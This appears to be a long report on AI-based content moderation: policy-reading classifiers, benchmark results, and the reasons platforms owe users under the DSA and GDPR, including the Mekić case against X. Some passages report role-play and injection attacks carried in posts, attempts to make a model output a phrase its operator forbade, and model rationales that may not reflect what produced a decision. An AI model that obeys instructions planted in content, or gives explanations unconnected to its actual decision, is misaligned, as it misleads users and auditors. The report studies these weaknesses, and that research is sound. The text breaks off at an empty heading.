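AWS has since automated part of this work. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a tool that identifies the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests. An airline that never wrote a test about denied boarding could still end up with the faulty rule.

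## Models that read the written policy

A policy-reading model takes the policy in ordinary language, so it skips the translation into logic, a step at which AWS's service can lose a condition. Two openly available models work this way. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. CoPE, from the company Zentropi, returns only a 0 or a 1.

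### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by further training its general open-weight model, gpt-oss. It comes in two sizes, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives more detail about Safety Reasoner, the earlier internal tool. During training, Safety Reasoner labelled content under a policy and received a reward when its judgment matched a human expert's.

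In the main test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), each model received several policies at once and had to label the content correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of inputs, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it came from, 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would score 46%.

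The extra training helped less on ordinary tests. F1 on ToxicChat, a public set of questions people asked a chatbot, was 0.793 with the extra training, compared with 0.767 for gpt-oss. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

The model is also too slow to run on everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small classifiers to find relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only what they pass on. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. A post that the small classifiers miss is never checked against the written policy. If they catch 95% of violations and the reasoning model catches 90% of those, overall recall is about 86%.

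### CoPE and contradictory examples

A model that has learned what hate speech usually looks like can score well on most tests without using the policy. To prevent this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained their model on the same posts under conflicting policies. One hate-speech policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only threats of violence against a few. A subtle slight could violate the first policy but not the second, so the model can't predict the label from the post alone.

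They wrote five policies for each of seven subjects: a moderate one and four stricter or looser variations. For some subjects, they also wrote versions that differed in one detail, such as whether a particular group was protected.

This training works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model paraphrase a draft policy. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labelled a set of posts under both versions. Staff then read only the posts whose labels differed, clarified the draft and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

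The finished model has 9 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. On the researchers' own hate-speech test, it had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o. It scored lowest on harassment, at 0.73. On Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, it only tied with GPT-4o at 0.84, and LlamaGuard 3, which has fixed categories, scored 0.83.

The internal tests favour CoPE because the same team wrote the training and test policies in the same style. The team also left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. Real policies contain many such criteria, including the exception for people who share a threat to condemn it.

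Zentropi released a successor, CoPE-B, in May 2026. *CoPE-B-A4B* reports an average F1 of 0.81 over the seven subjects, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. These are again Zentropi's own tests, and ROOST, which distributes both models' documentation to safety teams, says that practitioners lack reliable benchmarks for models that accept any policy. CoPE-B's clearer advantage is speed, because it answers in one pass. A platform could run it on far more posts and save a slower reasoning model for the difficult ones.

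### Rewriting a policy as a prompt

A policy written for the public rarely works well as a prompt. Willner and Chakrabarti described this problem in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), before they helped build CoPE. They compare a list of categories to a series of sieves, where a post that fits an early category tends to stay there even if a later one suits it better. They therefore advise putting common categories first, which often means starting with what is allowed. They also define every important term and list what a category excludes before what it includes.

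OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria and examples close to the line. The ban on threats from the start of this report might become:

```
INSTRUCTION
Return 1 if the post violates this policy and 0 if it does not.

DEFINITIONS
Threat: a statement that someone will be physically hurt.
Target: a person the post names or otherwise identifies.

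DOES NOT VIOLATE (0)
The post quotes a threat and expresses disapproval of it.
The post contains a threat but no target.

VIOLATES (1)
Any other post that contains a threat against a target.

EXAMPLES
"I'm going to break Dana Hill's legs tonight."  -> 1
"A man wrote to Dana Hill that he'd break her legs.
Disgraceful."  -> 0
```

The rewritten policy settles questions that the original left open. "Somebody should break her legs" doesn't count as a threat under the new wording, because the definition covers only statements about what will happen. Someone who posts a screenshot of a threat she received, without comment, doesn't qualify for the exception, because the post doesn't express her disapproval. A prompt writer can change the policy in these ways without noticing.

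OpenAI also advises against words such as "generally", and asks writers to specify which policy prevails in a conflict. Its early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, work best, although detailed descriptions improved results in the Bluesky experiments. Longer policies apparently help only when the extra words add information. Palla and colleagues found that adding facts and examples to a policy raised average accuracy, while a wordier version of the same policy had the lowest accuracy of the styles they tried.

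Willner and Chakrabarti admit that policies written this way can be so repetitive that people struggle to read them. A platform may therefore end up with one policy for its users and another for its model, and an auditor would need to see the model's policy.

### Small changes in wording

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much the presentation of a policy affects a model's decisions. They had GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled, using several versions of the same policy. Bullet points and sections gave the best results. Converting the policy into data formats such as XML or JSON also changed the accuracy.

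Two versions of the prompt, one with changed punctuation and one with shorter sentences, had nearly equal accuracy (0.7890 and 0.7897) but gave different answers for some of the same requests. Two prompts that are each wrong on 21% of items can disagree on as many as 42% of them. This is the predictive multiplicity that Gomez and colleagues found in toxicity classifiers, except that a small change in punctuation, rather than a different random seed, can cause it here.

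Replacing the model can have a much larger effect. When Zentropi moved from the first CoPE to CoPE-B, precision on sexual content fell from 0.98 to 0.69 on the same test with the same policy, so the share of flags that were wrong rose from 2% to 31%. Zentropi says that matching the policy more closely to the operator's own labelled examples can fix this, and it advises customers to revise their policies for the new model.

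Palla and colleagues identify five difficulties, including sensitivity to wording and the conversion of policies into prompts. They also warn that platforms may start to prefer rules that models handle easily over rules that suit their communities. CoPE's training policies are a mild example, because the team chose them partly for how consistently a language model could apply them. Another difficulty is that policy staff now need to understand models, while engineers who edit prompts are making policy, often without training in it.

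The last difficulty is accountability. If the model removes the post condemning the threat to Dana Hill, the fault may lie with the policy writer, with the engineer who turned the policy into a prompt, with the company that supplied the model, or in a combination that none of them tested. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a version history that records each change and the reason for it, but they worry that documenting every small edit would be a burden. Saving each version takes little work, though, and retesting after each one takes more. The platform is the natural party to answer for the result, since it chooses both the prompt and the model and can test them together.

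### Several violations and changing rules

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for two situations that most tests leave out. In the first, a post breaks several rules and the model must find them all. Of the 1,400 texts, 980 break at least one rule, and 81% of those break two or more.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when every label counted equally and 0.54 when every category counted equally. It was good at common violations such as insults, which appear 575 times, and poor at rare ones such as drug abuse, which appears 34 times. Missing one of a post's violations matters even if the post is removed for another, because an author who successfully disputes the cited violation could then find that her post still breaks a rule nobody had mentioned.

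The second part gives models 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, each for a different setting. Each set allows anything it doesn't forbid. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, but the rules for live esports chat forbid insults about gender and allow most others. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 with the shopping rules and 0.51 with the esports rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them.

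That is plausible, but some of the drop would occur anyway, because the esports rules forbid much less and precision falls when violations are rarer. For example, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of permitted texts has a precision of 0.79 if 45% of texts break the rules, and 0.53 if 20% do.

The labels are another weakness because three language models voted on each text, and people decided only when all three disagreed. Dong and colleagues also tested at least two of these models, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1, which probably raised those models' scores.

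Unlike a rule layer, a model that reads the policy can be misled by instructions in a post, because it receives both as text. In the benchmark, attacks that asked DeepSeek-v3.1 to play a role lowered its category-averaged F1 from 0.57 to 0.42. In a related chat test by OpenAI, users tried to make a model output a phrase that its operator had forbidden. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model withheld the phrase 51% of the time and the larger one 73%, both somewhat worse than the general models they were built from. An attacker can also fool the feature models in a hybrid system, but the text of a post can't change a rule that requires two conditions to be met.

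### Reading the content or combining the rules

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the steps of a decision separately. They split public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 individual rules and recorded 92 relations between them. In an "override", for instance, an exception for raising awareness replaces a ban. They then assembled 2,166 posts, each with an image and text, and experts reviewed the posts.

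The table gives the highest score in each group. The last row is the percentage of posts that a model got right in every context, and the others are macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| Step | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 | Open general models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the single rules that the post meets | 69.3 | 63.0 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules affect each other | 64.8 | 37.1 | 86.7 |
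| Tell whether there is enough information to decide | 58.6 | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the audience and purpose are known | 67.1 | 63.5 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly for every audience and purpose tested | 34.7 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Lu and colleagues call the second step, relating the rules, the main bottleneck. That is clearly true of the open models, and the problem is worse for safety models. LLaVAGuard, which specialises in unsafe images, had the highest score of all on rules about visible content, at 83.7, but scored zero on overrides. The three leading commercial models, however, are about as far behind the experts at reading the content as at relating the rules. Their best score is 21.9 points below the experts' on each step.

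The second step is also an odd test of moderation, because the model sees the policy but no post, and has to name each relation. A model could apply an exception correctly without knowing to call it an override. The final row is closer to real use. Human experts rarely went wrong when the audience or purpose changed, while the best models stayed correct across those changes on barely a third of the posts.

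The reading errors also vary by type of condition. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 on conditions about what a post shows, but 67.4 on conditions about why someone shared it. Exceptions usually depend on why the post was shared.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how exceptions between rules affect accuracy. Models read 1,000 conversations with a chatbot and must list exactly the rules that each conversation violates. GPT-5.5, the best model, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. The model judges most rules correctly, but a longer policy gives it more opportunities for error. The policies average about 21 rules, so if errors were independent, these results would correspond to about 97%, 95% and 91% accuracy on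 each rule.

Together these results suggest dividing the work between code and a model. The relations between rules are part of the policy, so an expert can check them once and code can apply them to every post, but a model has to read each new post. A rule layer could therefore remove much of the second kind of error, but it would still depend on a model to recognise that a post condemns the threat it quotes.

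Policy-reading models may become parts of such systems instead of replacing them. OpenAI's guide suggests having Osprey, the rule engine from Discord, call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous cases. Osprey would log which rule called the model and what the model returned.

### Can written reasons serve as an audit record?

The same log would contain the model's rationale, which OpenAI presents as a way to keep decisions auditable. A rationale is easier to read than a score of 0.83, but it may not describe what produced the label.

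OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. It chose not to train the reasoning text directly, partly to keep it useful for monitoring. The final answer contains a separate, short rationale. The guide recommends asking the model to decide first and then justify the decision briefly, so the rationale is a post-hoc explanation. Users may not see either text. Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, a download page for the model, describes the raw reasoning as meant for developers and safety staff, not the general public.

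Liu and colleagues at Meta found that rationales can drift toward the expected label, which is another reason for doubt. More reasoning also does not reliably improve the decision. When Dong and colleagues turned on DeepSeek-v3.1's reasoning mode, its F1 on changing rules rose from 0.60 to 0.65, but its category-averaged F1 on multiple violations fell from 0.57 to 0.47.

A better way to test whether a model's answer depends on the policy is to change only the policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PolicyShiftGuard*, with 265 images and 2,000 combinations of image and policy. A nude photograph, for example, might be acceptable under a policy for medical education and forbidden under one for families. They used three models to report the facts about each image and then applied the policies in code, so the correct labels for grading the policy-reading models came from a hybrid system.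 Their policy-shift score, out of 100, credits a model only when it correctly handles a reversal between policies.

| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with reasoning | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B without reasoning | 48.1 | 18.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

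GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning and has the same F1 as GPT-5.4, but it rarely handled the reversals correctly. Reasoning helped Qwen, though Qwen still failed most of the time. These failures show that a fluent argument from the policy is weak evidence that the model based its decision on the policy. They don't prove that any particular rationale was false, since a model can base its decision on a policy it has misread.

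An auditor can run the same kind of experiment on a single decision. Suppose a model keeps the post "A man wrote to Dana Hill that he'd break her legs. Disgraceful." and cites the exception for condemnation. The auditor could run it 20 times with each of three versions of the policy, with results like these:

| Policy | "Keep" if the exception mattered | "Keep" if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
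| Exception deleted | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Unrelated clause deleted | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The first row shows how stable the decision is. The last row is a control, needed because any edit can shift the answer a little. In the middle column, the model kept the post because of the exception. In the right-hand column, it would have kept the post anyway, perhaps because it didn't classify a quoted threat as a threat. The auditor can't determine from this experiment which other ground the model used, and if two grounds were each sufficient, deleting either one wouldn't change the decision.

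CoPE gives no reasons, but it is easier to test in this way. An auditor can read the probability it assigns to "1" and see how far an edit moves it, without repeated runs. Since the weights are public, she can also run the exact model that made the decision, which researchers could never do with Perspective. To do this she needs a record of the post, the full prompt, the model version and its settings, and that record would be more useful to her than the rationale.

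### Rules by the millions

Some legal scholars doubt that these models follow rules at all. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which leave more of the judgment to whoever applies them. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that Facebook's hate-speech policy developed from loose standards into detailed rules, while its enforcement moved the other way as language models took over. They describe the models as applying "rules by the millions", tiny unwritten rules that adapt to context.

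Taken literally, the phrase fits almost any classifier. Perspective gave every possible comment a score, so a long enough list of if-then rules could describe its behaviour. The number of implicit rules therefore doesn't distinguish language models from other classifiers.

The phrase also makes the models sound more consistent than they are. Even a tiny rule should treat like cases alike, but changes in punctuation altered some of GPT-4o-mini's answers, and one of Meta's experimental models sometimes gave contradictory answers on the same example. Some of what looks like a subtle rule for a particular context may just be noise.

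Keydar and colleagues' warning about a gap between the policy as written and the policy as enforced is better supported. The low policy-shift scores are direct evidence of this gap, as is von Cossel's experiment, in which prompted models flagged Holocaust denial under a provision that doesn't cover it.

The size of the gap can vary, however. Keydar and colleagues illustrate their argument with a prompt from an online tutorial. The prompt never defines hate speech, so any reader, human or machine, would have to use discretion. They accept that further training could make a model follow the rules, but expect that very strict training would make it lose the sensitivity to context that makes it useful. Song and colleagues report more encouraging results with PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which they built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training on matched pairs of policies raised the model's policy-shift score from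 4.8 to 72.1. On policies that differed from those in training, the score rose from 0 to 70.4. These policies were simple enough to express in code, so the method may work less well on a ban that depends on irony or intent.

Any remaining discretion changes what counts as an adequate explanation. Keydar and colleagues point out that someone applying a rule can justify the decision briefly by showing that the case falls within the rule, while someone applying a standard has to explain how they weighed the competing considerations. If a platform's model reached a decision by weighing context, the user needs an explanation of that weighing, and citing rule H2.f doesn't give her one.

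## The law: what reasons a platform must give

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users reasons for a decision, whichever kind of software made it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers how organisations handle personal data, can also require an explanation. Neither law requires a particular software design, but some designs make decisions much easier to explain.

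### Five duties under the Digital Services Act

Five articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) directly affect automated moderation. Under Article 14, platforms must publish their restrictions in clear language and describe the tools they use to enforce them, including algorithmic decision-making. A platform with an end-to-end classifier can publish its policy and describe the classifier in general terms. A platform with a rule layer doesn't have to publish its code or thresholds, but the rules it runs should match its terms. If a rule forbids something that the published terms allow, the platform has no contractual ground for removing it. The same applies to the longer version of a policy that a platform writes for a language model.

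Article 15 requires platforms to report at least once a year on their automated tools, with indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. This applies to rule layers as much as to classifiers, so a platform that publishes a readable rule must still measure how often it goes wrong.

Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The duty covers demotions and account suspensions as well as removals. The statement must describe the restriction, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also give the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, name the law or contract term it applied, and explain why the content breaks it.

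A rule layer's log supplies most of the required information. With an end-to-end classifier, the platform can name the policy it trained the classifier to enforce, but a moderator or another model has to explain why a particular post breaks that policy. Because the platform must state the ground it "relied on", a post-hoc explanation that cites a plausible ground doesn't meet the requirement if that ground played no part in the decision.

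Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform need not tell a spammer which rule it applied. As worded, the exemption depends on what the content is, not on how the software classified it. A charity whose donation link is mistaken for spam is therefore still entitled to a statement of reasons, but the platform is unlikely to send one if it believes the charity is a spammer.

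A user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise these complaints and bars the platform from deciding them solely by automated means. The first decision can still be fully automated. A person reviewing a classifier's decision has to judge the post afresh. If a hybrid made the decision, the reviewer can also check which feature was wrong.

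Article 21 lets the user go to a certified outside dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body can compare the post with the platform's terms without learning how the software works.

A platform could satisfy these five articles using a word list, a neural network or a team of moderators. It is less clear whether Article 17 covers a chatbot that withholds its own answer, because the article protects information the user provided.

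### Is a category code "clear and specific"?

In practice, many statements contain little more than a code. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million statements that platforms filed with the Commission over ten days in November 2023. Facebook cited the same section of its terms for every violation. To describe the facts, Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts, and both merely repeated that the item violated the terms. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok gave the facts in one sentence about having acted on its own initiative. AliExpress was more specific, telling one seller, for example, that the brand name on a listing was wrong.

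These statements are three years old, and the database copies leave out personal data, so the users may have received fuller notices. But the problem persisted in 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites a 2025 study that used language models to match TikTok's statements to clauses in its policies, which would have been unnecessary if the statements had identified the clauses precisely.

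A code such as "violence and incitement" refers to a ground but doesn't explain why the post falls under it, and Article 17 requires both. The statement must also be as precise and specific as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and let the user make effective use of the available remedies. If the woman who condemned the threat to Dana Hill receives only the code, she can't tell whether the platform missed her condemnation or forbids quoting threats altogether, and she would need a different argument in each case.

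A platform could reply that some codes need no further explanation, which is sometimes true. "Nudity" may be enough for a nude photograph. It could also argue that detailed explanations are impractical for millions of decisions, but that argument is less convincing when a rule layer produces the details automatically.

It is harder to say whether "reasonably possible" refers to the system the platform has or to one it could have built. On the first reading, a platform could reduce its duty by choosing a more opaque classifier. On the second, Article 17 would come close to prescribing an architecture after all. Kaushal and colleagues leave open whether generic statements comply. The most sensible reading is probably that a bare code is enough only when it makes the fault obvious. In other cases, a platform could use an opaque classifier but would have to obtain an explanation some other way.

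### Error rates that can't be compared

Since the second half of 2025, platforms have had to follow a common template for their Article 15 reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the first such reports from eight large social networks with the 630 million statements that the same companies filed for that period. The first three columns of figures below come from the platforms' reports. The last column is calculated from them:

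share violating = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The denominator is the number of errors, both missed violations and wrong flags, per violating item. The formula assumes a platform measured all three figures on the same sample.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
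| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible (145%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |

The platforms evidently measured different things. TikTok's figures fit a sample in which nearly everything broke the rules, perhaps because the sample drew on posts that TikTok's systems had already flagged. Such a sample can easily overstate recall because it leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may therefore reflect a more realistic test rather than a worse classifier. A program that never flagged anything would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% on the implied sample. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one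 sample.

Very large platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language, which matters because error rates can differ widely between languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of its content.

The platforms' reports also conflict with their statements of reasons. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains only about 170,000 matching statements. X reported 20.9 million such actions, but the database contains no matching statements. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. The Commission's figure of 43% for fully automated decisions depends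 on the same labels, so it may be far from the true share.

Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or procedures produce the two sets of figures. An auditor can't learn from either source how often software alone decides. A rule layer wouldn't solve this by itself, since a platform can keep a good internal log and still report badly from it.

### The logic behind an automated decision

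The GDPR offers another way to get an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 gives people access to their personal data and, for these decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

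The EU Court of Justice explained that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* describes the dispute as partly about whether this meant disclosing the algorithm. The Court held that it did not, and that a complex formula would not be enough because the explanation has to be intelligible to the person affected.

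In a hybrid system, the procedure is the rule and the values of its features. Publishing a classifier's weights would not satisfy the Court, and neither would a formula. But the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which an operator can calculate for any model.

This suggestion fits awkwardly with the Court's reasoning that an explanation is mainly meant to let the person contest the decision. An author who learns that her post would have stayed up without the word "break" has only what Huang and Grote call recourse. It would be much more useful to tell her, "We would have kept your post if our software had recognised that you were condemning the threat", because she can show that she was condemning it. To give that answer, the system needs a feature for condemnation.

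The law is also unclear about when a decision counts as fully automated if a person is nominally involved. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Users could make the same argument about moderators who nearly always follow a classifier's score. German courts disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) reports that an appeal court in Stuttgart treated a credit score as mere profiling, because someone else made the actual decision, and refused to order disclosure of the exact weights. Courts in Dresden had taken a different view, and their cases are pending before Germany's highest civil court.

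The GDPR does not give users a general right to an explanation of moderation decisions. Deleting a single comment will often have too small an effect to qualify under Article 22. Restricting an account that someone uses for work is more likely to qualify, and an Amsterdam court ruled against X in such a case.

### Danny Mekić and the hidden restriction

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, posted on X a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. His post contained the word "kinderporno" (child pornography). X's software flagged the post and hid his account and posts from search results. X didn't tell him, and he learned of the restriction from users who couldn't find him.

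Mekić asked X for his data and an explanation. After a further review on 16 October, X found that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. A month later, X answered his data request by referring him to parts of its privacy policy. Its lawyers did not identify the post that had led to the restriction until January 2024, after he had sued.

Mekić brought two cases and represented himself in both. In the GDPR case, X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had set the parameters of its detection system. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this argument in an order of 4 July because no person took part in the decision to restrict him (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). It found the effect significant because he used the account professionally and because a link to child abuse material could have had serious consequences for him. The court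 ordered X to provide information that would help him contest the decision, such as the factors its system had used. He had not asked for the algorithm, and the court added that he had no right to it.

This reasoning also applies to rule layers. People write every rule in such a system, so if writing the rules counted as human involvement, almost no rule-based decision would fall under Article 22. The court described X's software as selecting posts by certain words, which would make it about as readable as moderation software can be. The software made the common mistake of treating a mention of those words as a use of them. X could have given Mekić a truthful reason in one sentence, but it didn't, and he spent months in court as a result.

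The second ruling came a day later, under the DSA. According to *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024), X argued that search visibility was not an essential part of its service and that explaining every such restriction would be disproportionate. The court held that hiding an account from search restricts its visibility, so Article 17 applied, and that X should have sent a statement of reasons without being asked. It rejected the proportionality argument because Article 17 contains no general exception for disproportionate effort. Mekić received the $1.87 he had claimed, a share of his subscription fee. The court didn't order X to issue a new statement because he had by then received an explanation and the restriction had ended.

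Leerssen points out that hiding an account from search is fairly easy to prove, because anyone can search for it. A user whose posts rank lower may never collect enough evidence to sue. Official records may not help either, since X reported no automated decisions in Kaushal and colleagues' sample from November 2023, a month after Mekić's restriction.

X appealed the GDPR order. By then it had released notes from Guano, its internal record of actions on each account, but with large parts blacked out as trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and ruled on 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges went through the redactions section by section and rejected most of them. They found that X had not shown how Mekić could evade its systems by learning which moderation labels his account carried, and that the labels from its advertising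 system only expressed a level of reliability and didn't reveal how the system worked. The court let X withhold employees' names, and also the exact times of automated actions because these might show bot operators how fast its defences respond.

This distinction also makes sense for other platforms, because it separates the results recorded about one person from the logic that would help others evade detection. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos had argued for much the same distinction in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, an expert opinion for the appeal. Under it, a user can see most of a hybrid system's log. For example, the entry "Exception: no" shows her what the system recorded about her post without revealing how the model detects exceptions.

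The ruling doesn't entitle every user to all the data they request. Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that it applied existing law to one case, but showed that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. She also confirmed that X had to comply at once (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, 2026). The penalty for not complying was €4,000 a day, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

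A court in Ghent reached a similar result, awarding the Belgian politician Tom Vandendriessche more than €27,000 over hidden restrictions by Meta. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that Meta had not disclosed that it was making automated decisions about him, or the logic behind them.

### Does the AI Act require explainable moderation?

The EU's AI Act does not require ordinary moderation systems to be explainable, though people often assume it does. The Act's main duties on documentation, human oversight and accuracy apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and influencing elections, but not removing posts or suspending social media accounts. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social networks, but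 the final text left them out.

Article 86 does give people a right to an explanation from the organisation using a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. A moderation tool could be covered if it were used for a listed purpose, for example if a delivery company used it to monitor couriers' messages and decide whom to dismiss.

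The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and Reed Smith reports that the Council and Parliament have since agreed on amendments to the Act. The delay makes little difference to most platforms, because the DSA and the GDPR already govern the reasons they must give.

### Judgments left to AI in US law

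The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 17. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from many lawsuits over how they moderate content, and the First Amendment limits how far the government can interfere with their moderation choices. Texas and Florida passed laws that restricted moderation and required platforms to explain individual removals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but the majority treated a platform's selection of posts for its main feed as protected expression.

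Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts that take a certain position and build an algorithm to find them, the Constitution protects their judgment even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. But she doubted whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what is hateful.

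The design of the software could therefore matter more in US constitutional law than under the DSA. A rule such as "threat AND target AND NOT exception" is plainly a choice people made. A detailed policy written for a language model probably is too, although the model may not follow it. A one-line prompt about hateful content is close to Barrett's example, but her opinion was a concurrence and left the question open. Stronger First Amendment protection makes it harder for a state to require explanations, so a readable rule would help the platform rather than the user.

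### What each design could truthfully tell the user

Suppose a platform wrongly removes "A man wrote to Dana Hill that he'd break her legs. Disgraceful." Under Article 17, every design needs the same opening and closing:

> We removed your post throughout the EU, with no end date. Our software found it and made the decision, and no person reviewed it. We acted on our own initiative under our policy on violence. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, and qualified staff will supervise the review. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court.

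The explanation in the middle depends on the system. An end-to-end classifier supports only this:

> We trained our software on posts that reviewers had marked as breaking this policy. It gave your post a score of 0.83, and we remove posts that score 0.80 or more. We do not know which part of your post led to this score.

A hybrid system supports a more specific notice:

> We remove threats against an identifiable person unless the author quotes the threat to condemn it. Our software recorded a threat and an identifiable person, but no condemnation. If any of these findings is wrong, tell us which one.

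With a policy-reading model, the platform could write:

> We gave a language model your post and our policy, and it classified the post as a violation. We then prompted it for a reason, and it generated this one: "The post describes physical harm to a named person." The model generated this reason after classifying the post, so it may not be what led to the decision.

Only the hybrid system's notice identifies the error, the missed condemnation. The author could also object that the policy-reading model's reason ignores the exception. But the platform couldn't be sure that the model had ignored it, and rerunning the model with the objection attached might produce the same answer for a different reason.

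A hybrid that uses weighted rules or overlapping concepts often couldn't give such a clear reason. Even with the simple rule, the platform should cite the words "break her legs" as the threat only if the feature model returned that passage.

The classifier's notice is accurate but probably falls short of Article 17, because it doesn't explain why the post breaks the policy. The platform could fix this by having a moderator review the post and write the explanation before the notice goes out. A moderator who checked the post against the policy would probably notice its last word, and would need the authority to restore the post. The notice would also have to drop the sentence saying that no person reviewed the post.

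## Meta's account bans: what a user can contest

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can remove a post or permanently disable an account. EU law requires it to give reasons and handle complaints in both cases. In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of users complained that Meta had banned them without a usable reason or a real appeal.

### Reported cases

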